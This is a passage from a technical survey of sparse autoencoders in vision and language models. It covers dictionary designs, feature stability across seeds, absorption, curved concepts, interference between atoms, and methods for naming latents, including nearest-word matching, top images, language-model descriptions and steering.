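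The archetypal design restricts the atoms themselves. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build each atom as a weighted average of real activations. Using hundreds of millions of activations for this would be impractical, so they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and keep only the cluster centres. If the rows of $C$ are these centres, the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

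where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. The term $\Lambda$ lets every atom move a limited distance away from its average. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $C$ fixed. The restriction works with any rule for choosing active latents, and Fel and colleagues mostly combine it with TopK.

### What each design assumes about concepts

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that an encoder determines the shape of the region in which a latent can be active, and therefore which concepts the latent can isolate. With ReLU or JumpReLU, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from everything else. If a model stored brightness along a line, for example, grey would lie between black and white, and no flat boundary could separate it from both.

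A TopK SAE keeps only the highest-scoring latents active, so a latent for grey could be active in the middle of the line and inactive at both ends. Which latents stay active depends mostly on the activation's direction, because doubling an activation doubles every score (ignoring offsets) and leaves the same latents on top. TopK therefore relies on concepts differing in direction, and has trouble with concepts that differ only in strength. It also gives every input the same number of latents, although some concepts may need one dimension and others several. ReLU and JumpReLU can vary the number of latents to match.

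The table gives Hindupur and colleagues' conclusions for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. The other entries follow from how the designs work.

| Design | Which latents are active | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | All with a positive score | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | All above their own threshold | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
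| TopK | The $k$ highest for each token | Concepts differ in angle and have the same dimension |
| BatchTopK | The highest in the whole batch | The number of concepts varies between inputs around a set average |
| Matryoshka | Usually as in BatchTopK | A small set of general concepts gives a useful first description |
| Matching pursuit | One at a time, from the remainder | Each new concept adds something that the earlier ones left out |
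| Archetypal | As in the design it is combined with | Meaningful directions lie near averages of real activations |

Images vary greatly in complexity, so a fixed $k$ is questionable. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) compares an image of an eagle in flight with one of a man in sunglasses showing his lobsters. A value of $k$ that suits the second image may force irrelevant latents onto the first. BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary, but a token can have many high scores because several latents are redundant, not because it contains more. SoftSAE therefore adds a small network that predicts a suitable $k$ for each input.

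Two SAEs with the same design and $k$ can reconstruct the same activations about equally well but divide them into different features. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained TopK SAEs with a penalty on every positive score that TopK sets to zero, provided the latent is among the top $k$ for another image in the same batch. On a supervised ViT with $k = 32$, explained variance changed only from 77.6% to 78.0%, but the average share of a latent's activating images that came from its most common class rose from 24% to 38%. For CLIP ViT-L/14, that share rose from 22% to 28%, again with almost no change in reconstruction.

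### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also affects the features. In what is called feature splitting, a larger SAE might replace a smaller one's single latent for dogs with separate latents for terriers, spaniels and retrievers. Both dictionaries contain accurate descriptions, but the count of "dog features" rises from one to three for the same vision model.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents a flamingo as the sum of a bird direction and a flamingo direction, which are at right angles and have length 1. An SAE with one atom for each direction needs two active latents, with an L1 penalty of 2. If the flamingo atom points halfway between the two directions, one latent with a value of 1.41 reconstructs the same activation exactly. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution. The bird latent then fires on sparrows and gulls but not on flamingos,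 and someone looking at its activation map could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't recognise flamingos as birds.

These image examples are hypothetical. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a case from language models where a latent for words starting with L can fail to fire on "lion" because a more specific latent fires instead. The "Elsewhere" latents in DINOv2, which don't fire on the animal itself, could be a similar effect in vision. Matryoshka training counteracts absorption because the latents in the first group must work without the more specific ones, so training favors a bird latent there that also fires on flamingos.

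### Training the same autoencoder again

To compare two dictionaries, one first has to match their latents. In *Archetypal SAE*, the comparison pairs every atom $a_i$ in one dictionary with exactly one atom $a'_{\pi(i)}$ in the other, and picks the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine similarity:

$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle.$$

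All atoms have length 1, so identical dictionaries score 1 even if their atoms are in a different order. Fel and colleagues ran each method four times on the same ImageNet activations, changing only the seed. They used activations from DINOv2, SigLIP, a supervised ViT and two convolutional networks. They did not test CLIP itself, but SigLIP also learns from images and text. The table shows results for DINOv2 with dictionaries of 2,000 atoms. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are older matrix factorisation methods.

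| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| L1 SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Archetypal SAE (relaxed) | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The second most important latent for the class "rabbit" in a TopK SAE had no close counterpart in another run, where the best match had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Changing 5% or 10% of the training data had a similar effect to changing the seed.

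A stability of about 0.5 could mean that half the atoms reappear and half are new, which is how Fel and colleagues read it as a first approximation. It could also mean that every atom moved by about 57 degrees, which would give the same average. Either way, 0.5 is far above chance, because the closest of 2,000 random directions to another random direction in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.12.

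The archetypal SAE is much more stable and reconstructs nearly as well, but some of this stability may come from how it is initialised. In the published pseudocode, the cluster centres are fixed and each atom starts at one of them. If all runs use the same centres, they start with the same dictionary whatever the seed, and would get the maximum stability score of 1 if training never changed it.

Two other tests give more reason to think that the archetypal atoms capture something real. Fel and colleagues measured how closely the atoms matched the directions that a classifier uses for its classes. For the supervised ViT, the average best match at 32,000 atoms was 0.29 for TopK and 0.50 for the most relaxed archetypal version. They also made collages of four objects each and checked whether single latents indicated which objects were present. On DINOv2, TopK reached 81% accuracy and the strict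 archetypal version 95%. Each collage drew its four objects from a set of 9 to 20, so always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time. The dictionaries also had exactly one latent per object, which made the task much easier than finding an unknown number of features.

The other seed comparisons come from language models. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder atom both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. They also tested GPT-2 and SmolLM. Adding latents or raising $k$ reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of the low overlap,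 because absorption increases with training, and longer training would then have reduced the overlap.

Latents without a counterpart can still be meaningful. In one run, Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other run had an average cosine of only 0.10. Even across nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared only in that SAE.

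Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted, for each latent in one SAE, how many of the other SAEs had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This criterion is looser because it ignores the encoder and lets several latents share a counterpart. About 52% of the latents had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. Training on up to 10 billion tokens didn't eliminate this unstable group, which levelled off at about 8%.

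L1 SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs in all three studies. On GPT-2, 81% of the L1 SAEs' latents were stable at a similar sparsity, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs. Greater stability doesn't always mean worse reconstruction. A JumpReLU SAE with slightly more active latents than a TopK SAE explained as much variance and had about a third as many unstable latents.

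An SAE can also reconstruct activations well long before its features become stable. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million tokens. But the share of its latents that met a strict matching criterion, like that of Paulo and Belrose, was only 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

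This experiment varied the amount of data, not the seed, so the percentages don't measure how well independent runs agree. In two of three example pairs the researchers published, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests the runs shared their starting weights. If so, independent runs might match less well. The result matters for vision because training an SAE on one embedding per ImageNet image provides only about 1.3 million distinct vectors. Reconstructing them well would not show that the SAE's latents are reproducible.

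### How much do random directions achieve?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual scores can distinguish a learned dictionary from a largely random one. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. One variant froze the atoms, and another froze the encoder weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" variant, every atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

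These restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and scored 0.87 compared with 0.90 on an automatic test of interpretability. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a test of whether a single latent can identify a given concept. They did slightly better on targeted edits to the model's behavior, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72.

Calling the soft-frozen SAEs "random" is somewhat misleading. A cosine of 0.8 allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any chosen direction. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these atoms can learn a lot. Even the SAEs with completely fixed atoms still learn when to use each one. High scores are therefore weak evidence that the particular atoms matter, as Korznikov and colleagues also conclude, but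 the experiment doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing.

Training SAEs repeatedly with different seeds can reveal a difference that these scores miss. SAEs with fixed random atoms would share almost none of them across seeds, while about half the latents in the GPT-2 SAEs reappeared in almost every run. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those latents were stable, yet their automatic descriptions could still score highly. So a trained SAE does pick up structure from the model's training, but a convincing description of a latent is not enough to show that the latent reflects that structure.

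In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data so that they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as is common in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs between 7% and 9%. Almost all the features they found were frequent ones.

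If real activations were like the first dataset, different TopK runs should agree almost completely. They don't, so at least one of that dataset's assumptions must be wrong for real activations. Differences in how often features occur could explain much of the disagreement, since the unstable latents in GPT-2 fired less than half as often on average as the stable ones. Another possibility is that some features are not single directions.

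### Curved concepts and shared subspaces

Suppose a vision model stored hue as a circle in a plane, with red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta in order around it. An SAE's activation values can't be negative, so it needs at least three atoms to cover the whole plane. One run might place them at red, green and blue, and another at yellow, cyan and magenta, each 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the first run. If all hues were equally common, both dictionaries would reconstruct the circle equally well. But the highest cosine similarity between their atoms would be 0.5, so a comparison with a cut-off of 0.7 would find no shared features.

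In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a dictionary can capture a manifold, meaning a curve or surface like this circle. A fixed group of atoms can span the space that contains the manifold, as the three colour atoms do, or the atoms can be landmarks along the manifold itself. Twelve evenly spaced landmarks around the hue circle would leave every hue within 15 degrees of one of them, so a single active latent could represent any hue with a squared error of at most 7%. A larger dictionary could add more landmarks, with no natural stopping point. This may explain some of what looks like feature splitting.

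Such shapes do occur in trained models. In DINOv2, the patch tokens of one image lie near a smooth surface, and Hindupur and colleagues cite work showing that the days of the week form a circle in language models. They also designed an SAE called SpaDE that allows for concepts of different dimensions and for curved boundaries, and they report that it recovers concepts that the standard designs miss. But SpaDE also builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged.

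Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in their unstable latents. They used singular value decomposition to find the main dimensions spanned by the unstable atoms in one run, and checked how well these dimensions described the unstable atoms in another. The first run's dimensions did almost as well as the second run's own, so the unstable latents covered largely the same space in both runs even though the individual latents differed.

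They also showed in an artificial example that this can happen. In 32 dimensions, they created 80 features with unrestricted directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the plane had a counterpart in another run only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs agreed on the plane itself far better than chance.

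This is a good answer to the charge that unstable latents are just noise, but it has limits. In GPT-2 the unstable atoms spanned about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. That leaves SAEs far more room to differ than the plane in the colour example. The researchers also say their result doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing random groups of stable latents damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The descriptions of unstable latents mostly concerned fragments of words or punctuation. The visual equivalent might be latents for small details of texture, but these experiments don't cover vision models.

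### When overlapping atoms interfere

Atoms that divide up a curved concept have to overlap. Neighbours among the twelve hue landmarks would have a cosine of 0.87, which looks like severe interference if one considers only their directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that it also matters how often two latents are active together, and how strongly. For latents $i$ and $j$ they define effective interference as

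$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}.$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the atoms, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both latents are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activation values on those inputs. If only one hue landmark is active at a time, $\pi_{ij} = 0$ and the overlap causes no interference. DINOv2's nearly opposite atoms for white shirts and black shirts also don't interfere if they never fire on the same patch.

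A small overlap between two atoms can matter more than a large one if the atoms are active together more often. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.3 that are active together on 1% of inputs, with an average product of 4, have an effective interference of 0.012. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.05 that are active together on 40% of inputs, with the same average product, have an effective interference of 0.08.

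The value is positive when the two contributions reinforce each other and negative when they partly cancel, and neither sign is good or bad in itself.

How much overlap remains between atoms depends partly on the SAE. Costa and Tolooshams show mathematically that when the encoder rows have to equal the atoms and there are no offsets, training pushes atoms that are active together towards right angles. With offsets or separate encoder weights, the atoms can keep overlapping because the encoder can correct for the overlap. SAEs trained on Pythia-160M followed this pattern, and those trained on images of handwritten digits behaved similarly. The angles between atoms are therefore uncertain evidence of how the underlying model arranges its concepts.

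### Using a dictionary as an inventory

A single dictionary doesn't reliably list everything in a model exactly once. If it has no latent for umbrellas, the vision model may still represent them, since another seed or a larger dictionary might have produced such a latent. The number of latents also doesn't show how many concepts the model represents, and a count of named latents applies only to the dictionary they came from.

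How to handle this depends on why the runs differ. If they mostly divide the same subspaces differently, an inventory should list the subspaces. The name of an unstable latent would then describe one possible way of dividing a subspace, much as "yellow" and "red" mark two places on the same colour circle. But if different runs find features that the others miss, the remedy is to combine several dictionaries. The nine runs on Pythia suggest that a combined list would keep growing for a long time.

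In either case, latents that recur in nearly every run are the best candidates for features of the model. Gerasimov and colleagues collected atoms from several runs, built a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often and trained it briefly. The new SAE had far fewer unstable latents than the originals and explained nearly as much variance. Recurrence doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, because every run could share the same bias, such as a preference for frequent features.

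Seed dependence also complicates comparisons between two vision models, or between two stages of training. If each had its own SAE, the dictionaries would differ somewhat even if the models were identical. Lim and colleagues avoided this by applying one SAE to CLIP before and after adaptation. A comparison with separate SAEs needs a baseline, such as the number of latents that fail to match between two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds.

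## How does a feature get its name?

Training gives each latent an encoder row and an atom but no name. Researchers name latents afterwards, in five main ways. The table lists what each method needs and whether it would work on DINOv2, which has no text encoder.

| Where the name comes from | What it needs besides the SAE | Works on DINOv2? |
|---|---|---|
| A person describes the top images | Images | Yes |
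| The word whose text vector lies nearest to the atom | A text encoder that shares the atom's space, and a vocabulary | No |
| The word that activates the latent most | A text encoder, a vocabulary and latents that fire on text | No |
| A language model describes the top images | Images and a language model that accepts them | Yes |
| A language model describes the effect of switching on the latent | A language model attached to the vision model | Only with such a model attached |

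A latent can get two different, reasonable names because the naming methods depend on different parts of it. Top images and top words show when the latent fires, which depends on its encoder row. The nearest text vector and the effect of switching the latent on depend on its atom.

### A person describes the top images

The simplest method is to run a large set of images through the model and the SAE, sort them by a latent's activation, and have a person look at the top ten or so and write down what they have in common. With a patch-level SAE, the person can also see which patches are active. Because the person can use any phrase, a name can be as specific as "the shaded side of a white wall".

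The method is slow. At one minute per latent, naming all 49,152 latents in PatchSAE would take 819 hours, or about 20 forty-hour weeks. The top images are also a tiny share of the images that activate a latent, and weaker activations may come from something else.

A more basic problem is that several properties often occur together. Suppose a latent fires on the heads of northern cardinals. It could respond to the colour red, to the crest or to the species, and looking at more cardinals wouldn't show which. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes two latents that fire on nearly the same regions of the same images. The researchers had to change the latents' values to discover that one tracked whether a pattern was present and the other tracked how dense it was. They expect this problem to be worst in datasets of closely related categories, such as bird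 species.

Even a correct description of a feature covers only what activates it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that top images that look coherent don't show that the feature influences the model's output.

### The word nearest to the atom

CLIP makes it possible to name latents without looking at any images. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), Rao, Mahajan and colleagues introduced a method that compares each atom directly with the text vectors of words. They wanted to use named latents as the inputs of an image classifier without choosing the concepts first.

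They trained L1 SAEs on CLIP's final embeddings of the images in CC3M, a dataset of about three million captioned pictures. Most of their experiments use a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, ResNet-50, but they repeated some with two vision transformers. The ResNet-50 embedding has 1,024 dimensions, and the SAE has 8,192 latents.

For the vocabulary $V$, they took the 20,000 most frequent English words. CLIP's text encoder $T$ turns every word $v$ into a vector, and latent $i$ gets the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its atom $a_i$:

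$$\text{name}(i) = \arg\max_{v \in V}\; \cos\big(a_i,\, T(v)\big).$$

The printed formula has "arg min", but the researchers' description makes clear that they choose the closest word. Their SAE has no offsets, so if latent $i$ alone were active, the reconstruction would point exactly along $a_i$. The method therefore treats the atom as the embedding of an imaginary image containing only this feature, and finds the best one-word caption for that image.

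Suppose an atom has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with "dog", 0.23 with "puppy", 0.22 with "leash", and less with every other word. The method returns only "dog", even though "puppy" is just 0.01 lower and the three words together suggest that the latent might respond to young dogs on leashes.

Now suppose another latent responds to a visual pattern that has no English word. The method always returns the nearest word in its vocabulary, here "mosaic", with a cosine of 0.13. This is weak evidence for the name, because the nearest of 20,000 random directions in 1,024 dimensions would have roughly the same cosine. Real word vectors are not random, so this comparison is only a rough guide. If the cosine is not reported, "mosaic" looks as trustworthy as "dog". One remedy is to reject names whose cosine falls below a threshold.

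Rao and colleagues checked the names in a user study with 22 participants. They sorted the latents by the cosine between atom and name, and drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle and five from the bottom 2,000. For each latent, participants saw twelve top images from three datasets and rated on a five-point scale whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it. The study also included nine of CLIP's own neurons, which the researchers had named with an earlier method.

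The SAE's latents generally scored higher than the neurons on both questions. Latents with a low cosine did poorly on the first question because participants often couldn't find a common concept. Some latents had a clear concept but a poor name. With only five latents in each group, the study supports the general pattern but is too small to give a reliable error rate. The names that the paper illustrates with images, such as "turquoise", "fog" and "asleep", come from latents that the researchers selected for their high cosines.

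They also compared the names with human labels in SUNAttributes, a dataset of scenes with 102 labelled attributes, this time using those attributes as the vocabulary. For each image, they divided the number of attributes that appeared in both the labels and the names of the active latents by the number that appeared in either. The average was 18.3%, compared with 22.0% when they skipped the SAE and matched images with attributes directly in CLIP. The SAE had learned its latents without information about these attributes, so a perfect match was unlikely.

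Some names are poor because the vocabulary lacks a better one. Two latents were both named "tree", although one responded to Christmas trees and the other to trees in fields. When the researchers added "christmas tree" and "tree in field" to the vocabulary, each latent got the right phrase. When they removed "tree" instead, the names became "ornaments" and "branches". Two latents for bridges were named "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" with a larger vocabulary, but "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with famous bridges of these types, when the vocabulary lacked the word "bridge".

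"Prague" is the wrong name, but it is clearly related to the images. CLIP learned from captions, and a caption for a photo of an old arch bridge may well mention the city. The nearest word can therefore be something people write about such images rather than something visible in them.

The method also needs the atom and the words to be in the same space, which rules out SAEs on the residual stream.

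### What the modality gap does to names

CLIP's training doesn't force an image's vector to coincide with its caption's. In practice, image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of the shared space, and researchers call the distance between them the modality gap. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* that two images, or two texts, are on average closer to each other than an image is to a text.

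A short calculation shows how the gap can affect the nearest word. Let $m$ be the average text vector and write each word's vector as $T(v) = m + c_v$, where $c_v$ is whatever distinguishes that word from the average. If the vectors have length 1, the cosine between an atom and a word is

$$a_i \cdot T(v) = a_i \cdot m + a_i \cdot c_v.$$

The first term is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect which word wins. But it varies between latents, which makes their cosines hard to compare. Suppose one latent has a first term of 0.15 and its best word adds 0.08, while another has a first term of 0.05 and its best word adds 0.15. The first latent's name has a cosine of 0.23 and the second's only 0.20, so a threshold of 0.22 would keep the first name and reject the second, although the second word fits its latent much better. One could subtract the average text vector before comparing, but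 $c_v$ may still include properties that only texts have, such as how common a word is.

A different problem arises when an SAE learns from images and texts together. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of images and captions from the COCO dataset, for four models including CLIP and SigLIP. For every latent they calculated a modality score, the share of its average activation that comes from images:

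$$\text{modality score}(i) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_i]}.$$

A latent for umbrellas that fired equally on photos of umbrellas and on the word would have a modality score of 0.5. Most latents scored close to 0 or 1, including almost all of the most heavily used ones. A text-only latent could have an atom very close to the vector for "umbrella", so that the name would seem excellent even though the latent never fired on a picture. Anyone explaining images with a mixed SAE should therefore check the modality score before trusting a name.

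Names from text vectors would be useless if image latents and text latents pointed in unrelated directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by using each atom as a classifier, predicting whether an embedding came from an image or a text from its position along the atom's direction. For many atoms, especially in CLIP and in a model called AIMv2, the accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. Such an atom hardly encodes modality, even though its latent fires for only one modality.

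The SAE's cut-off explains this. Suppose a latent scores 0.30 on photos of surfboards and 0.26 on captions about surfboards before sparsification, and the cut-off is 0.28. The latent then fires on all the photos and none of the captions, although their scores differ only slightly. This helps explain why comparing atoms with words can work even for latents that never fire on words. However, many of the most heavily used atoms did separate images from texts very accurately. Part of such an atom encodes that the input is an image, and no word in the vocabulary corresponds to that part.

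Papadimitriou and colleagues also measured which image latents and text latents belong together. Their bridge score is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i(\text{image})\, z_j(\text{caption})\big]\;\langle a_i, a_j\rangle,$$

with the average taken over matching pairs of images and captions. It is high when latent $i$ tends to fire on an image while latent $j$ fires on its caption, and their atoms point in similar directions. A visual latent for surfboards was connected in this way to a whole group of text latents for related descriptions. The researchers use the score to study how the models align images with text, but it could also help with naming. A group of related captions would give a fuller description of the latent than the single nearest word, although someone would first have to name the text latents.

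These dictionaries also depend on the random seed. When the same researchers trained five SAEs with different seeds on SigLIP 2, the average similarity between matched atoms was only 0.16. For the 512 latents with the highest average activation, which accounted for about 99% of all activation, it was 0.92. The latents that changed from run to run were the rarely used ones, even though many of these had clear subjects, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts.

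### The word that activates the latent most

If a latent fires on text as well as images, one can feed every word in a vocabulary through the text encoder and see which one activates it most:

$$\text{name}(i) = \arg\max_{v \in V}\; z_i\big(T(v)\big).$$

This method has an advantage over the nearest-word method, which always returns a name, because it leaves a latent unnamed if no word activates it. For most SAEs on CLIP, however, a large share of latents would go unnamed because they fire only on images.

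Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, avoid the problem by training a new CLIP model whose output is already sparse. They add a ReLU after the final projection and increase the number of output dimensions 72-fold, from 768 to 55,296. The contrastive loss stays the same. The model has no decoder and doesn't reconstruct anything, so it isn't an SAE, but its output dimensions play the same role as an SAE's latents.

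The ReLU is probably why these latents respond to both images and text. Because no latent is negative, the similarity between an image and a caption is a sum of terms $z_i(\text{image})\,z_i(\text{caption})$, each zero or positive, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A pair can score highly only if the same latents are active in both. A latent that fired only on images would add nothing to the sum and would make the image vector longer, which would lower the similarity. An ordinary SAE's loss does not reward latents for responding to both. Qin and colleagues calculated modality scores for Sparse CLIP and found that most latents responded to both images and text.

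Their vocabulary of 98,619 words combines the first word of every group of synonyms in WordNet, a large database of English, with the 20,000 most common English words. To see whether the names fit, they compared each latent's top words with its top images from a random sample of 80,000. They report a close match for most latents. A latent for dogs, for example, responded to photos of dogs, to abstract logos and to the written word in an image.

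The top word can still be misleading. One latent responded to British currency, buildings and food, and the researchers call it "British", but its top words were mostly names of cities, so using only the top word would have named it after one city. The researchers noticed the same pattern in many other geographical latents. Another latent responded to both dog roses and rose hips, the flower and fruit of the same plant, so neither word alone would be complete. The top word can also have several meanings. If it were "crane", one would need the images to find out whether the latent responds to birds or to building sites.

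Names can also go out of date during training. Qin and colleagues examined the same latents after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. The dog rose latent first responded to red fruit and various creatures, then mainly to rose hips, and finally to dog roses as well. Another changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham". Most latents responded to both images and text after 1% of training, but some of their early meanings had little to do with the final ones.

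Training sparsity into CLIP had little effect on its general accuracy. The version used for naming averaged 75.1% over six image classification benchmarks, the same as a comparable model without the changes. It was worse at finding the COCO image that matches a caption, getting 41.8% right compared with the other model's 45.5%. The main limitation is that the names apply only to this new model, because an existing CLIP model may have learned different features.

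### A language model describes the top images

Researchers can give the task of describing the top images to a vision-language model, a language model connected to an image encoder. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* before comparing it with their own. For the usual procedure, they average a latent's activation over all patches of an image and pick the five images with the highest averages. They then give the model these images and ask it to describe, in one sentence, the element highlighted in all of them. They mark the active patches either by masking out everything else or by laying a green heatmap over the image.

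This method scales to thousands of latents and can produce whole phrases, but it keeps the weaknesses of the human version. The model is given only a handful of images, and when several properties occur together, its description may pick out the wrong one. Averaging over patches also favours large areas, as PatchSAE's patch counts do. Ferrando and colleagues found that the descriptions improved as they searched more images, but the gains shrank beyond about 15,000.

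The model can also write a poor summary of good images. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, found that direct summaries by vision-language models were often poor. They therefore had a vision-language model write a short description of each masked image and a larger language model condense the descriptions into one explanation. The second model never receives the images, so anything the first one leaves out is lost.

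They trained their SAE on image patches and text tokens together, inside the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which allows an extra check. The language model writes one explanation from the images that activate a latent and another from the texts, then judges whether they agree. Agreement is good evidence for a name, although the same model writes both explanations and could make the same mistake twice. Disagreement may mean that the latent responds to more than one concept. In one of their examples from an ordinary SAE, the latent that best matched a park bench also fired on grass, so no summariser could have found a single concept for it.

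Gu and colleagues measured how much information is lost when a text description replaces a latent's top images. They showed a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, two new images that were similar overall but differed strongly in how much they activated the latent, and asked the model to predict which one activated the latent more. They gave the model either the top images or only a description it had written from them.

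For DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 on two bird datasets and one car dataset, 59% to 63% of predictions based on the text descriptions were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on the images were more accurate in every case, by up to 5.9 percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy was 71% to 74% with the descriptions and less than one point higher with the images. Descriptions seem adequate for the broad differences between ImageNet categories but fall further behind images when the categories are very similar. The researchers also note that many features are hard for people to describe or to match with any predefined dictionary.

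These percentages probably overstate how well the method works for an average latent, because the test excluded latents that were active on more than 0.1% of images or that often fired on the background.

### Switching on the latent in a blank image

Ferrando and colleagues' own method doesn't need example images. They give a vision-language model a plain white image and change the vectors inside its vision encoder. At one layer, they add the atom of latent $i$ to the vector $h_j$ at every position $j$:

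$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha\, a_i.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and the researchers chose it using a validation set of 500 latents. The rest of the encoder then runs as usual, and the attached language model describes the "image" it receives. This description becomes the latent's name. The researchers call this naming method steering, which is also the general term for changing a latent's value to see what happens.

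They tested it on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, with TopK SAEs of 8,192 latents trained on ImageNet images. They scored the resulting names with four automatic measures:

- For IoU, a segmentation model marks the part of an image that fits the name. The score is the area this part shares with the latent's active patches, divided by the total area that the two cover.
- For AUROC, an image generator draws pictures from the name. The score is the probability that such a picture activates the latent more than a random ImageNet image does, so 0.5 is chance.
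- The activation score is the latent's average activation on the generated pictures.
- The CLIP score is the cosine between the name and the active regions of the top images, measured in a separate CLIP model.

The table compares steering with naming from top images, and with a hybrid in which the researchers add the atom while the model looks at those images. The top images always have masks.

| SAE | Naming method | IoU | AUROC | Activation | CLIP score |
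|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer | Steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| | Top images | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| | Hybrid | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | Steering | 0.204 | 0.773 | 1.473 | 0.182 |
| | Top images | 0.194 | 0.782 | 1.453 | 0.188 |
| | Hybrid | 0.196 | 0.810 | 1.691 | 0.190 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | Steering | 0.220 | 0.655 | 0.141 | 0.191 |
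| | Top images | 0.224 | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.199 |
| | Hybrid | 0.228 | 0.823 | 0.254 | 0.199 |

Steering alone is close to the top-image method on IoU but has a lower AUROC for all three SAEs. The hybrid does best on every measure except IoU at Gemma's later layer. All four measures depend on which images or patches activate the latent. This may put steering at a disadvantage, because its names describe what the atom does inside the model.

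To test whether a language model would produce plausible descriptions for any added direction, the researchers repeated the procedure for 1,000 latents with random directions of the same length. The AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.439, so the names from random directions contained no useful information about the latents. The CLIP score fell only from 0.186 to 0.179, which suggests that it barely distinguishes good names from bad ones.

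Individual names can still be made up. When the researchers showed Gemma 3 the white image without switching on any latent, the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions described an empty white space. The 27-billion-parameter version described a stylised bird in flight, even though it gave the best names overall. The researchers had told the model that the image highlights some element, which may encourage it to invent one. A steering name that mentions a bird therefore needs to be checked against the description of the unsteered white image.

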